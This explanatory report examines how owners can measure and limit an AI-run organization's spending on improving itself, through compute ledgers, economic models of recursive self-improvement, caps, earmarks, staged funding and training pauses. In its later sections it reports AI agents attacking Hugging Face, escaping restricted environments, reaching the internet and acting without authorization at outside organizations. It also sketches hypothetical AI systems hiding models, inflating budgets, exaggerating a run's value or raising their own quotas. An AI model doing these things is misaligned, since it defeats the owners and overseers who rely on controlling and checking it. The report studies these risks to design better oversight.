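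In the example, an auditor can use the unexplained 2 to 4 points to estimate how much undeclared training to look for. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the $10 million general training run used 4 million chip-hours, so undeclared training would have taken roughly another 1.3 to 3 million. The ledger lists 7 million idle hours and 16 million hours of external inference, and either category could include that training. If the auditor samples those hours and finds no training, an efficiency gain becomes a more likely explanation. The company should then be able to name the method and demonstrate it by training a small model with and without it.

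The opposite mismatch, in which spending doubles and scores stay flat, is also informative. The experiments may have failed, or the company may be storing synthetic data for a later run. It may also be keeping a better model from the testers. To check for that, the owners should have the testers examine the ledger again to see which models have been doing the company's work.

If capability scores match what the reported spending would predict, the accounts are probably accurate, but the owners may still not want the spending. A match is least reassuring when the AI systems can influence both measures. For example, if an affiliate trained a model on its own chips and ran it there, the spending would not appear in the company's accounts, and the testers would not know the model existed.

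## Whether a rising share warns of recursive self-improvement

When capability grows faster than expected from an organization's spending, the cause may be ordinary, such as a cheaper training method, or it may be recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems improves the next. METR's best guess is that AI use caused most of Anthropic's recent speedup. Principals need to know whether this effect could compound, and whether a rising self-improvement share would be an early enough warning.

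### The feedback loop in one equation

Economists often describe research with an equation from Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation. Applied to AI, it is

$$\text{growth rate of } A = \delta \times \frac{R^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

Here $A$ is the efficiency of AI systems, meaning the useful work they do per unit of compute, and $R$ is research input, such as the number of researchers. The constant $\delta$ sets the units. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1 and is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If $R$ stays fixed, growth slows as $A$ rises. In traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required increasing research effort, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

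The result can change once AI does the research. More efficient systems do more research on the same chips, so $R$ becomes $A$ multiplied by the compute available, $K$:

$$\text{growth rate of } A = \delta \times K^{\lambda} \times A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

If $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, each improvement speeds up the next, even with no new chips or people. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. The next two doublings take about 8.5 and 6 months if $\beta$ is 0.5, and about 17 and 24 months if $\beta$ is 1.5.

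Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this condition to AI in 2025. They assumed that AI had already automated all AI research, and asked how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. This number is $\lambda/\beta$ in the equation, and progress speeds itself up if it is above 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives Eth and Davidson's range as 1 to 4. Other central estimates run from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

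Tadepalli drops the assumption of full automation and finds that efficiency and capability, meaning the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks.

Both rates of return need to exceed 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, but both plausible ranges extend below 1 (0.45 to 2.52 and 0.60 to 8.22). Both rates exceeded 1 in 49 percent of 200,000 random draws from the published evidence, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for more of the uncertainty than all other inputs combined.

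The capability estimate is less reliable than its size suggests. Tadepalli derives it from METR's time horizons and from how long people take on 96 of METR's tasks, and concludes that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the research work that people still do. But METR chose those tasks to test AI systems, and they may not resemble the work researchers usually do.

### Whether compute would limit the loop

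The second equation leaves out the chips that researchers need to test their ideas. If a thousand automated researchers have to share the chips that ten people used, most of them may spend their time waiting for results.

How much a rising share matters depends on whether thought can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, measure this with the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor. If it is above 1, more thinking can make up for a shortage of chips, and recursive self-improvement could sustain itself as long as ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If it is below 1, chips limit progress however many automated researchers there are. Self-improvement could then sustain itself only if ideas became easier to find as the field advanced, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

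They estimated the elasticity from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, so they looked at how far each company shifted from staff to compute. This gave an estimate of 2.58, well above 1. They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest models. Those experiments became more expensive relative to wages because the models grew so quickly. The new estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the same data support both sides of the dispute.

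The data were also limited. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company spent $1 on it for every $3 on training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in that year implies more than $9 of other research compute for every $1 spent on final training runs, so the two sources must define research and training differently. An error of the same factor every year would matter little, but if the true ratio changed over time, the assumption could badly distort the second estimate. With compute ledgers covering several years, researchers could measure the ratio instead of assuming it.

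### How strong the loop was in September 2026

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* concludes that the loop of AI improving AI was probably not yet self-sustaining. It assumes a return to research of 1, because efficiency and research input each grew about threefold a year. At that return, the loop sustains itself if each doubling of efficiency makes AI capable enough to double research effort. A doubling adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so each point has to raise research effort by roughly 15 percent.

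Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude had made them about four times as productive. These figures imply a productivity gain of about 9 percent per point, compounded. According to the paper, the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the loop further below the threshold.

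This conclusion could easily change. The survey appeared with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the points and the productivity gain don't quite match. Anthropic's later staff polls gave a 12-fold gain. Over the same 16 points, that would be 17 percent per point, which is above the threshold, but over 20 points it would be 13 percent, which is below it. Those polls are weak evidence, but nobody has a better measurement of the number the result depends on.

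The paper also argues that the gain per point is probably rising, since a model that can run experiments helps researchers much more than one that completes lines of code. Its finding is therefore compatible with Tadepalli's. It measures how strong the loop has been recently, with people still doing much of the research, while Tadepalli asks where current trends lead as AI takes over more of that research.

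### The ceiling on what a higher share can do

The self-improvement share affects progress through research compute:

$$\text{research compute} = \text{share} \times \text{total compute}$$

A company that raises its share from 50 to 100 percent doubles its research compute, but it then has no compute left to serve customers or to shift to research. Anthropic's share probably rose from 52 to 66 percent in a year, so shifting the rest could multiply its research compute by at most another 1.5. The delivery company, whose narrow share is 29 percent of compute, could multiply its research compute by at most 3.5.

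Total compute and efficiency have no such ceiling. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity has been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. Tadepalli's central estimate is that efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At these rates, a fixed share supports about eight times as much research each year as the year before, so doubling the share has only the same effect as about four months of ordinary growth.

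| | Share | Total compute | Efficiency | Effective research compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 100 | 1 | 60 |
| Share rises to its maximum | 100% | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Share falls, the rest grows for a year | 40% | 330 | 2.5 | 330 |

In the last row, effective research compute grows 5.5-fold while the share falls by a third. A self-sustaining loop could therefore begin at an organization whose share is flat or falling.

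The share also doesn't determine whether a fully automated loop sustains itself. If $K$ in the second equation is the share multiplied by total compute, doubling the share raises the growth rate once, by at most a factor of two. Whether growth then speeds up or slows down depends on $\lambda-\beta$, which doesn't depend on the share. Similarly, in Whitfill and Wu's model, the share of inference compute devoted to research changes the number of automated researchers but not the conditions for an explosion. Raising the share could therefore make a self-sustaining loop start sooner, or produce a burst of progress that fades.

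*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* identifies a narrower share that matters while people still do some of the research. The strength of the loop depends on the fraction of research spending that goes to inference, because that is how a company buys AI labor. The paper cites evidence that one index point is worth roughly as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of a model. Given the paper's other figures, the 30 percent value implies that the loop sustains itself once inference takes about 51 percent of research spending. At 15 percent, inference would need slightly more than the entire budget. These results assume that companies divide their spending efficiently, and the paper reports finding no data on the actual fraction.

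OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Since no share can exceed 100 percent, it must have started at 1 percent or less. A total that already counted all research compute as self-improvement would not show this rise.

In a second feedback loop, better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips, which are used to produce better models. For a company that sells AI, this loop may work best if much of its compute serves customers, so progress could speed up while the share spent on improving its own AI falls. If the company's principals responded to acceleration by capping that share, the cap might not affect this loop.

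### Whether the share moves before progress does

The share could plausibly rise before, alongside or after faster AI progress. It would rise before if an organization saw that its models had become useful researchers and moved chips to them months before the improved successor was ready. It would rise alongside progress if agents took over research tasks one at a time. It would rise after if faster progress persuaded investors to pay for more training, or if an organization had booked its chips a year earlier and could only gradually change how it used them.

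Chan and colleagues concede that many of their metrics, including the compute breakdown, are lagging indicators, so by the time one looks worrying, there may be much less time to respond. They also describe a case in which almost no spending metric would help. AI could do nearly all the research while progress was still held back by the need for people to set its direction. If AI then took over that task too, progress could accelerate sharply while the spending figures changed only slightly.

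Anthropic's accounts don't show whether its share rose before or after the company's speedup. The share rose between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and METR dates the speedup from October 2025, between those periods. To establish the order, researchers would need monthly figures for the share, efficiency and capability, covering several years and preferably several companies. They would also need to know how many chips had gone to research only because customers bought less than expected.

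An experiment would be better evidence of cause than monthly figures. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that AI companies randomly vary how much labor and compute research teams get and compare their progress. That would be expensive, so it also suggests a cheap substitute: asking managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The experiment should be easier in an AI-run organization, because an agent team can double in size for a month without hiring anyone. The delivery company's owners could order such a trial and have outsiders judge the results.

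### Indicators of who does the research

The self-improvement share measures how much an organization spends on research but not whether AI or people do it. Several narrower figures come closer.

Chan and colleagues suggest comparing internal with external inference, using the categories in their compute breakdown. If a company simply grows, both should rise. If internal inference grows faster, AI may be doing more of the company's research, or more of its office work.

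They also propose the capital share of research spending, which is Metric 13 on their list:

$$\frac{\text{compute costs for research and development}}{\text{total research and development spending}} \times 100$$

The share is a percentage of total spending, including wages and other costs. Automation raises it, but Chan and colleagues note that larger training runs, higher chip prices or waste can raise it too. The share may also fail to rise despite automation, because people can become more valuable while a few essential tasks still need them. A company might therefore keep hiring researchers even as AI takes over most of their old work.

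*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends two further figures. One compares inference spending on models used for AI research with human researchers' salaries. The other compares the compute used for experiments that AI designed and coded with the compute used for experiments by people.

An invented example shows how much these indicators can differ. A human-run developer spends $55 million on training and experiments, $5 million on research agents, $40 million on researchers' pay and $50 million on external inference. For simplicity, the research agents account for all of its internal inference. Each of the last three columns changes one thing: the company spends another $5 million on agents to replace half its researchers, chip prices rise by 50%, or the company adds a $60 million training run.

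| Indicator | At the start | Agents replace half the researchers | Chip prices rise by half | Larger training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research share of all compute | 55% | 57% | 55% | 71% |
| Capital share (Metric 13) | 60% | 76% | 69% | 75% |
| Internal as a percentage of external inference | 10% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Research inference as a percentage of researchers' pay | 13% | 50% | 19% | 13% |

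The share of compute hardly changes when agents replace half the researchers, but it jumps when the company trains a larger model in the usual way. Metric 13 changes in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them. The two inference ratios respond most clearly to automation, but the second falls when agents become cheaper to run, even if they do just as much research. The company should therefore report the agents' hours of work as well as their cost.

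Compute spent on AI-designed experiments isn't in the table because measuring it requires another tag in the ledger. It may be the most revealing of these figures, since a company short of chips will use them to test an AI's idea only if it expects the idea to be worth testing. But whether an experiment counts as AI-designed will often be a matter of opinion. If a person suggests a question, an agent designs the test and the person changes one setting, either could be credited with the experiment. Principals could instead record who chose the question, who wrote the code and who approved the compute.

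All of these indicators stop being useful in an organization that is already AI-run. If agents have replaced every researcher, Metric 13 is close to 100 percent, AI designs every experiment, and there are no salaries left to compare with inference. The delivery company's owners would learn more from estimating the return, which is how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Suppose efficiency doubled while that input rose from $100 million to $200 million, adjusted for chip prices, and doubled again after only another $100 million. The second doubling of efficiency took a 50 percent increase in input, so the return rose from 1 to about 1.7, which would be a stronger warning than any change in the share.

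### Anthropic's index of work led by Claude

Anthropic has published a more direct measure of automation, an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that the index rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August.

According to Tadepalli, Anthropic appears to have sorted its model research into 378 categories of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. The company published only the totals, so outsiders can't check which tasks Claude leads. It also used its own models to make the ratings. If Anthropic keeps updating the weights, the index would understate the increase in automation, because people stop spending time on tasks that Claude has taken over and those tasks would then count for less.

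Even so, the index rose at least 26-fold in six months, while research's share of Anthropic's compute rose by only about a quarter in a year.

How much a figure of 26 percent speeds up research depends on the work left to people. In Tadepalli's model, if AI can do a fraction $\alpha$ of research tasks, total research output can't exceed

$$(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

times what people could produce alone, however much compute the company adds. The symbol $\sigma$ measures how easily one research task can substitute for another, and Tadepalli's central value is 0.61. With $\alpha$ at 26 percent, the limit is about 2.2 times. With $\alpha$ at 63 percent, which halves the work left to people, it is about 13 times. The first figure is probably generous, because people still supervise the work that Claude leads. But the limit rises steeply, so the same gain in the index matters more at a high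 level than at a low one.

In September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. Later evidence came closer to showing one. The range around METR's estimate of the speedup includes a doubling, and Anthropic has disclosed that it met one of its own thresholds for the pace of progress.

Even a doubling of the pace of progress would not show that the loop sustains itself. Progress would have to keep accelerating without additional compute or people, and Anthropic's spending on compute almost quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speedup, but nobody knows how long the speedup would last if compute stopped growing. Pausing chip purchases would test this, and no leading developer has offered to do it.

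### Who has to report on internal use

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require some developers to report on how they use their own models, but not on how much they spend on them. Delaney and colleagues explain that the two laws have nearly identical wording. Frontier developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must consider whether their safeguards are adequate before using a model extensively inside the company. They must also report on these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq.

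Neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan, so a developer could comply without disclosing any of the indicators above. Delaney and colleagues offer their two spending comparisons as good practice beyond what the laws require.

The law is less certain in the European Union. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a product reaches the market. A developer could argue that one of these exemptions covers an agent working on its next model.

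The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is clearer, but it binds only the companies that sign it. Signatories must treat a model's ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. They must also tell the EU's AI Office how they have used a model and expect to use it, including to develop other models. That is close to what principals want to know, though signatories could comply without giving any figures for compute.

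Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up a system for companies to report confidentially how they divide their compute and what their capital share is, and perhaps publish only industry totals. Companies would object less to this than to having their individual figures published.

None of this would help the delivery company's owners. California's law applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The company's $10 million general training run would use roughly $4 \times 10^{24}$ if its chips ran at a quarter of their peak speed, about 4% of the threshold. To get quarterly figures on what their AI systems spend on research, the owners will have to demand them.

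## Earmarks, caps and staged funding as limits

Once the delivery company's owners have quarterly figures, they may decide that its AI systems spend too much on improving themselves. They could then reserve money for a stated purpose (earmarking), cap self-improvement spending, or release money in stages and decide at each stage whether to fund the next. Governments and investors have long used these limits when funding people who know more about the work than they do.

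### How US law limits public spending

The US Congress limits federal agencies' spending by purpose, time and amount. An agency may spend the money Congress appropriates only for the purposes Congress specified, and must usually commit it within a fixed period, often a year. The Antideficiency Act bars officials from committing more than Congress has appropriated, or committing money before it is appropriated. An official who breaks the Act can lose their job, and one who does so knowingly and willfully can face a fine or up to two years in prison. Almost no one is prosecuted, but agencies must report violations to the President and Congress.

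The delivery company's owners could copy this by granting $78 million for deliveries (including fine-tuning on route data), $20 million for self-improvement under the narrow count, and $2 million for evaluation and safety. A rule like the Antideficiency Act would also have stopped the company from signing its five-year, $200 million chip lease, because the owners had granted money for only one quarter.

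The company might still try to charge a training run to deliveries. In US practice, an agency can't pay for an expense from a general appropriation if a more specific one covers it, even after the specific one has run out. If the same rule applied to a company with a separate line for model training, the company would have to pay for a training run from that line, however much the run helped deliveries.

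Earmarks bind an agency only if Congress writes them into law. The Indian Health Service ran a program for disabled Native American children in the Southwest, then ended it in 1985 and moved its staff to a national program. Children who had been eligible sued. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the US Supreme Court held unanimously that courts could not review the decision to end the program, because Congress had given the agency a lump sum and had never set aside money for the program by law. Statements in committee reports about how the money would be used were not legally binding.

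If owners see a plan that includes $20 million for models and then approve "$100 million to run the company", they have also granted a lump sum. The plan records what they expected, but the company can change the plan without breaking any rule.

### When an earmark for deliveries pays for training

Even a well-written earmark can fail because money is fungible, meaning that one dollar can replace another. Suppose the delivery company earns $100 million from customers, and spends $70 million on delivery costs and $30 million on its AI. The owners add $10 million for deliveries only. The company spends it on vans that it would otherwise have bought with customer revenue, and uses that revenue to train its AI. Delivery costs are still $70 million, but AI spending has risen to $40 million. An audit of the earmarked account alone would miss this increase, because the earmarked money did go to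 vans.

This earmark sets a minimum for deliveries, which the company already exceeds, and no maximum for training. It would affect the company's choices only if it were larger than $70 million.

Money moves less freely in practice than in this example. Economists have found that grants to local governments often raise spending on the intended purpose by more than they would if the money were fully fungible. They call this the flypaper effect, because the money sticks where it lands. Habit and office politics may explain part of it, and principals shouldn't count on either in an AI-run organization.

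The owners could require that their money add to existing delivery spending rather than replace it, as US law does for some federal grants to schools. They would then have to work out what the company would have spent without the grant, which is difficult if orders are growing. Controlling all of the company's income is more reliable. US agencies generally have to hand any money they receive to the Treasury, so they can't exceed an appropriation by earning more. Similarly, the delivery company would find it hard to get around its earmarks if its customers paid into an account that the owners controlled.

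### Ceilings at national laboratories and defense contractors

US national laboratories have a closer equivalent to self-improvement spending. Contractors run the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, with government money. Under Laboratory Directed Research and Development, each director can choose some research to keep the laboratory's science strong. US law sets the budget for this at 5 to 7 percent of what the Department of Energy gives the laboratory for national security work. Congress has changed the ceiling several times, including in 2014, when it cut the maximum for the department's laboratories from 8 to 6 percent.

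The law includes a minimum because a laboratory that did only commissioned work might gradually lose the expertise it needs to do that work well. The delivery company's owners have the same reason to avoid capping self-improvement at zero. The department also bars laboratories from using the money to top up a project whose budget Congress has limited, or for a project that will need other funds to reach its goals. Both rules make it harder to use a small budget to get a larger one.

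Defense contractors do some research of their own choosing and include its cost in the overhead they charge the government. From 1970, the largest contractors had to negotiate a ceiling on these charges in advance. A contractor could spend more, but it had to pay the excess itself. Congress phased out these ceilings in the early 1990s.

A limit like this restricts how much research the funder pays for, but the contractor can still do more. It protected the government because a contractor's shareholders paid for any excess. At the delivery company, a $20 million cap on funding for model work would not protect the owners if the AI systems could spend customer revenue instead, because that revenue would otherwise be the owners' profit.

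### Capping a share, a sum or an amount of compute

Suppose the owners want to hold the narrow count at its present level. They could cap it at 20 percent of the budget, at $20 million, at 8 million chip-hours, or at the number of operations those chips now perform. These limits are the same today, but they would soon diverge. The table lists how much training each cap would allow after a single change, compared with today:

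| Change | 20% of budget | $20 million | 8 million chip-hours | Today's operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget triples | 3 times | Same | Same | Same |
| Price per chip-hour halves | 2 times | 2 times | Same | Same |
| New chips are twice as fast at the same price | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times | Same |
| A new method halves the operations needed | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |

A cap on the share of the budget spent on self-improvement is the loosest limit for a growing company. If the cap is 20 percent and the budget triples from $100 million to $300 million, the AI systems can spend $60 million on improving themselves. For a shrinking company, the share cap is tighter than a dollar cap. If the budget falls to $50 million, the share cap allows only $10 million, while a fixed cap of $20 million would allow 40 percent of the budget. The owners could apply whichever limit is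 lower.

A cap on operations limits the amount of training better than the other three, but it doesn't account for more efficient training methods. If efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, as Tadepalli estimates, the owners would have to cut the allowed operations by 60 percent every year to hold effective training steady. They also need capability tests to check whether that estimate fits their company.

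The AI systems could also loosen a cap on the share by inflating the total. Suppose a company with a $100 million budget and a 20% cap starts collecting $25 million of customs duties from its customers for the government. If it includes the duties in its budget, the total rises to $125 million and the cap rises from $20 million to $25 million, although the company has no more money of its own to spend. The owners should exclude money that only passes through the company.

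A cap that is too low can damage the service the owners commissioned. If they apply the 20 percent cap to the broad count of $30 million, the company has to cut $10 million. It could do this by cutting all of its fine-tuning on route data and all of its evaluation and safety work, while keeping its general training run, experiments and internal agents. Its spending would then meet the cap exactly, but parcels would arrive late and nobody would test the models.

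The owners can avoid this by capping only the narrow count and setting a minimum for safety work. Monitoring needs similar protection because it can use a lot of compute. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring of its models adds an estimated 20 percent to the inference compute it covers. If monitoring counted toward the cap, the company could do more training by monitoring its agents less.

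### Paying for a training run in stages

Venture capitalists rarely give a young company all its money at once. In *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, Paul Gompers (1995) studied 794 venture-backed companies and found that investors checked on companies more often in industries with fewer tangible assets and more research. They did this by providing funding that would run out sooner, so that the company had to ask for more. Investors can recover little from such a company if it fails, and its managers' actions are harder to judge. A training run is a similar investment, since a half-trained model has almost no resale value.

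The owners could divide the $10 million general training run into a $1 million trial with a small model, a $3 million partial run and a $6 million final stage. They would pay for each later stage only if the previous one had reached an agreed milestone, such as routes that are 5 percent shorter.

The company could reach that milestone on paper if it measured the result itself, for example by testing the new planner on easy routes. Outsiders should run the test, as with the trial at half the depots.

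Staging also becomes weaker as a run goes on. Suppose the owners approve the $10 million run because they expect it to be worth $12 million. After paying $4 million for the first two stages, they learn that it will be worth only $8 million. They would not have approved the run at that value, but they now have reason to finish it, because the last stage costs only $6 million. If they had learned this after the $1 million trial, they would have stopped, because finishing would have cost another $9 million. AI systems trying to get the run completed could exploit this by exaggerating its value at first and correcting the estimate later. The owners should therefore put the most demanding test in the first, cheapest stage.

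An investor's refusal to fund the next stage matters only if the company needs the money. A start-up without sales may have to close, but the delivery company could pay for the stage from its revenue, unless the owners also control that revenue.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent

The best-known compute earmark by an AI company shows how much an earmark's effect depends on its exact terms. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. It called the team its chief basic research bet but expected many other teams to contribute.

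OpenAI's pledge was for 20 percent of the compute it had secured by July 2023, so it didn't grow with the company. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and 1,000 three years later, the pledge would still be for 20 units, or 2 percent of the new total. Many people understood it as a promise of a fifth of all OpenAI's compute, which would be 200 units in this example.

OpenAI disbanded the team in less than a year. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, the journalist Jeremy Kahn (2024) cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to 20 percent. The team got its compute from the company's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter, and managers routinely rejected its requests for more. One source said nobody had defined how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 5 percent a year for four years, or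 1 or 2 percent a year at first and nearly everything in the last year. The sources were anonymous, but Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, also wrote publicly that it had sometimes struggled for compute.

According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team got only about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI told US senators in 2024 that it was still upholding the commitment, which it said had always covered safety work across the company. A breach is hard to prove because the four years don't end until July 2027 and OpenAI has published no account of the compute used. But a promise that outsiders can't test until it expires does little to limit a company's spending before then.

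Unlike an appropriation, the pledge had no separate account, no schedule and no outside body to enforce it. The same executives who made the pledge decided each quarter how much compute the team received. The delivery company could make a stronger commitment with the $2 million it spends on evaluation and safety by reserving at least 800,000 chip-hours for this work every quarter, on chips as new as those used for training, and letting the team's leader report any shortfall directly to the owners.

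### Pauses in training

OpenAI limited its training more directly in August 2026. After its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. It restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026).

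A second pause followed in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Both pauses are therefore over. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says the company now believes it should train frontier models without live internet access. It also lists GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company has held back.

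OpenAI decided when each pause began and ended. It did not announce until 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but neither had verified this.

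Pausing training doesn't necessarily reduce spending. OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes this testing as compute-intensive. If the delivery company paused its general training run for 11 days, it would still owe about $1.2 million in rent for the reserved chips. Its self-improvement share would hardly change unless it used those chips for deliveries.

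The September pause had a "real competitive cost", according to OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The company argues that shared standards would prevent more cautious developers from falling behind. It proposes a series of capability thresholds, measured partly by perplexity, the prediction score it has published for its models. Developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before their models pass each threshold. This resembles staged funding, except that developers would receive permission to continue at each stage instead of money. It would work only if somebody outside the companies could withhold permission and developers could not pass the test by reporting their own scores.

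At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out Anthropic's plans to delay some of its AI development. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, the company moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January and will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had recommended waiting 60 to 90 days.

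How much a waiting period slows a company depends on how often it releases models. If Anthropic produced a new frontier model every three months, a 14-day wait would keep the newest one out of capability research about 15 percent of the time. A 90-day wait would keep the newest one out almost all of the time, although Anthropic could still use older models.

The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders saw neither the original training date nor proof that Anthropic had moved it. It also points out that the 14-day rule exempts safety, security and alignment research, and that Anthropic decides which work qualifies. The objection is mostly right, though it overlooks the METR staff who now have access to some of Anthropic's internal systems. They might be able to confirm when training starts, but they can't make Anthropic wait.

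### Safety cases before frontier training

OpenAI has proposed a more formal check on new training, based on the safety cases that builders of aircraft and nuclear plants often write. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, applies the idea before deployment. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because new abilities make AI models harder to analyze than aircraft.

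According to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's AI training safety guidelines give several people the power to stop a training run. The training team first argues that its alignment methods, containment and monitoring are good enough. Someone from another team then writes a dissent that looks for gaps, and the training team has to answer it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Training also stops automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert within a set time.

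The automatic stop is the strongest part of this design because it works even if a busy executive does nothing. US appropriations have the same kind of advantage. When an agency's funding expires, it generally loses the authority to make new commitments unless Congress acts.

The individual vetoes are also stronger than a majority vote, but all the veto holders the report lists work for OpenAI. The guidelines give auditors and internal oversight bodies access to the safety case, which is not a veto. OpenAI's November post requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development. It says that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, and that a committee of the OpenAI foundation's board oversees them.

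A safety case also doesn't limit how much an organization spends. A run could pass every check and still take 90 percent of the delivery company's compute, and a small run within the budget could be dangerous. Owners who worry about both need a cap as well as a safety case. They should also have people write the dissent, because a second copy of the model that wrote the safety case may miss the same problems.

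### What chips and cloud contracts can enforce

A company's financial accounts usually show that it has broken a cap only after it has spent the money. A cloud contract could prevent the overspending. The delivery company's owners could sign the contract themselves and ask for separate research and delivery accounts. The provider would limit the research account to 8 million chip-hours a quarter, enough to run about 3,700 chips around the clock. Once the company had used up its hours, the provider would reject further research jobs until the owners approved more.

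The compute provider can enforce a limit on chip-hours, but somebody has to check that the chips in the delivery account aren't being used for research. The owners also need to control payments, or the AI systems could rent chips from a second provider. The provider also has a conflict of interest, because it earns more when the company buys more compute.

To limit the use of chips that the company owns, the owners would have to put the scheduler or the power supply under someone else's control. Neither measure would stop agents from using other people's computers. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. The report gives no indication that those agents were training models, but compute that an organization uses without paying for it would not appear in its budget.

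Limits in software also have to withstand the systems they restrict. The Tribune reports that during OpenAI's tests, its agents found flaws that let them escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the internet. The delivery company's AI systems might not need to find a flaw. If they manage the scheduler, they can raise their own quota, and if they manage the cloud account, they can approve their own request for more chips. The owners should give the passwords for both, and the authority to sign contracts, only to people who don't report to the AI systems.
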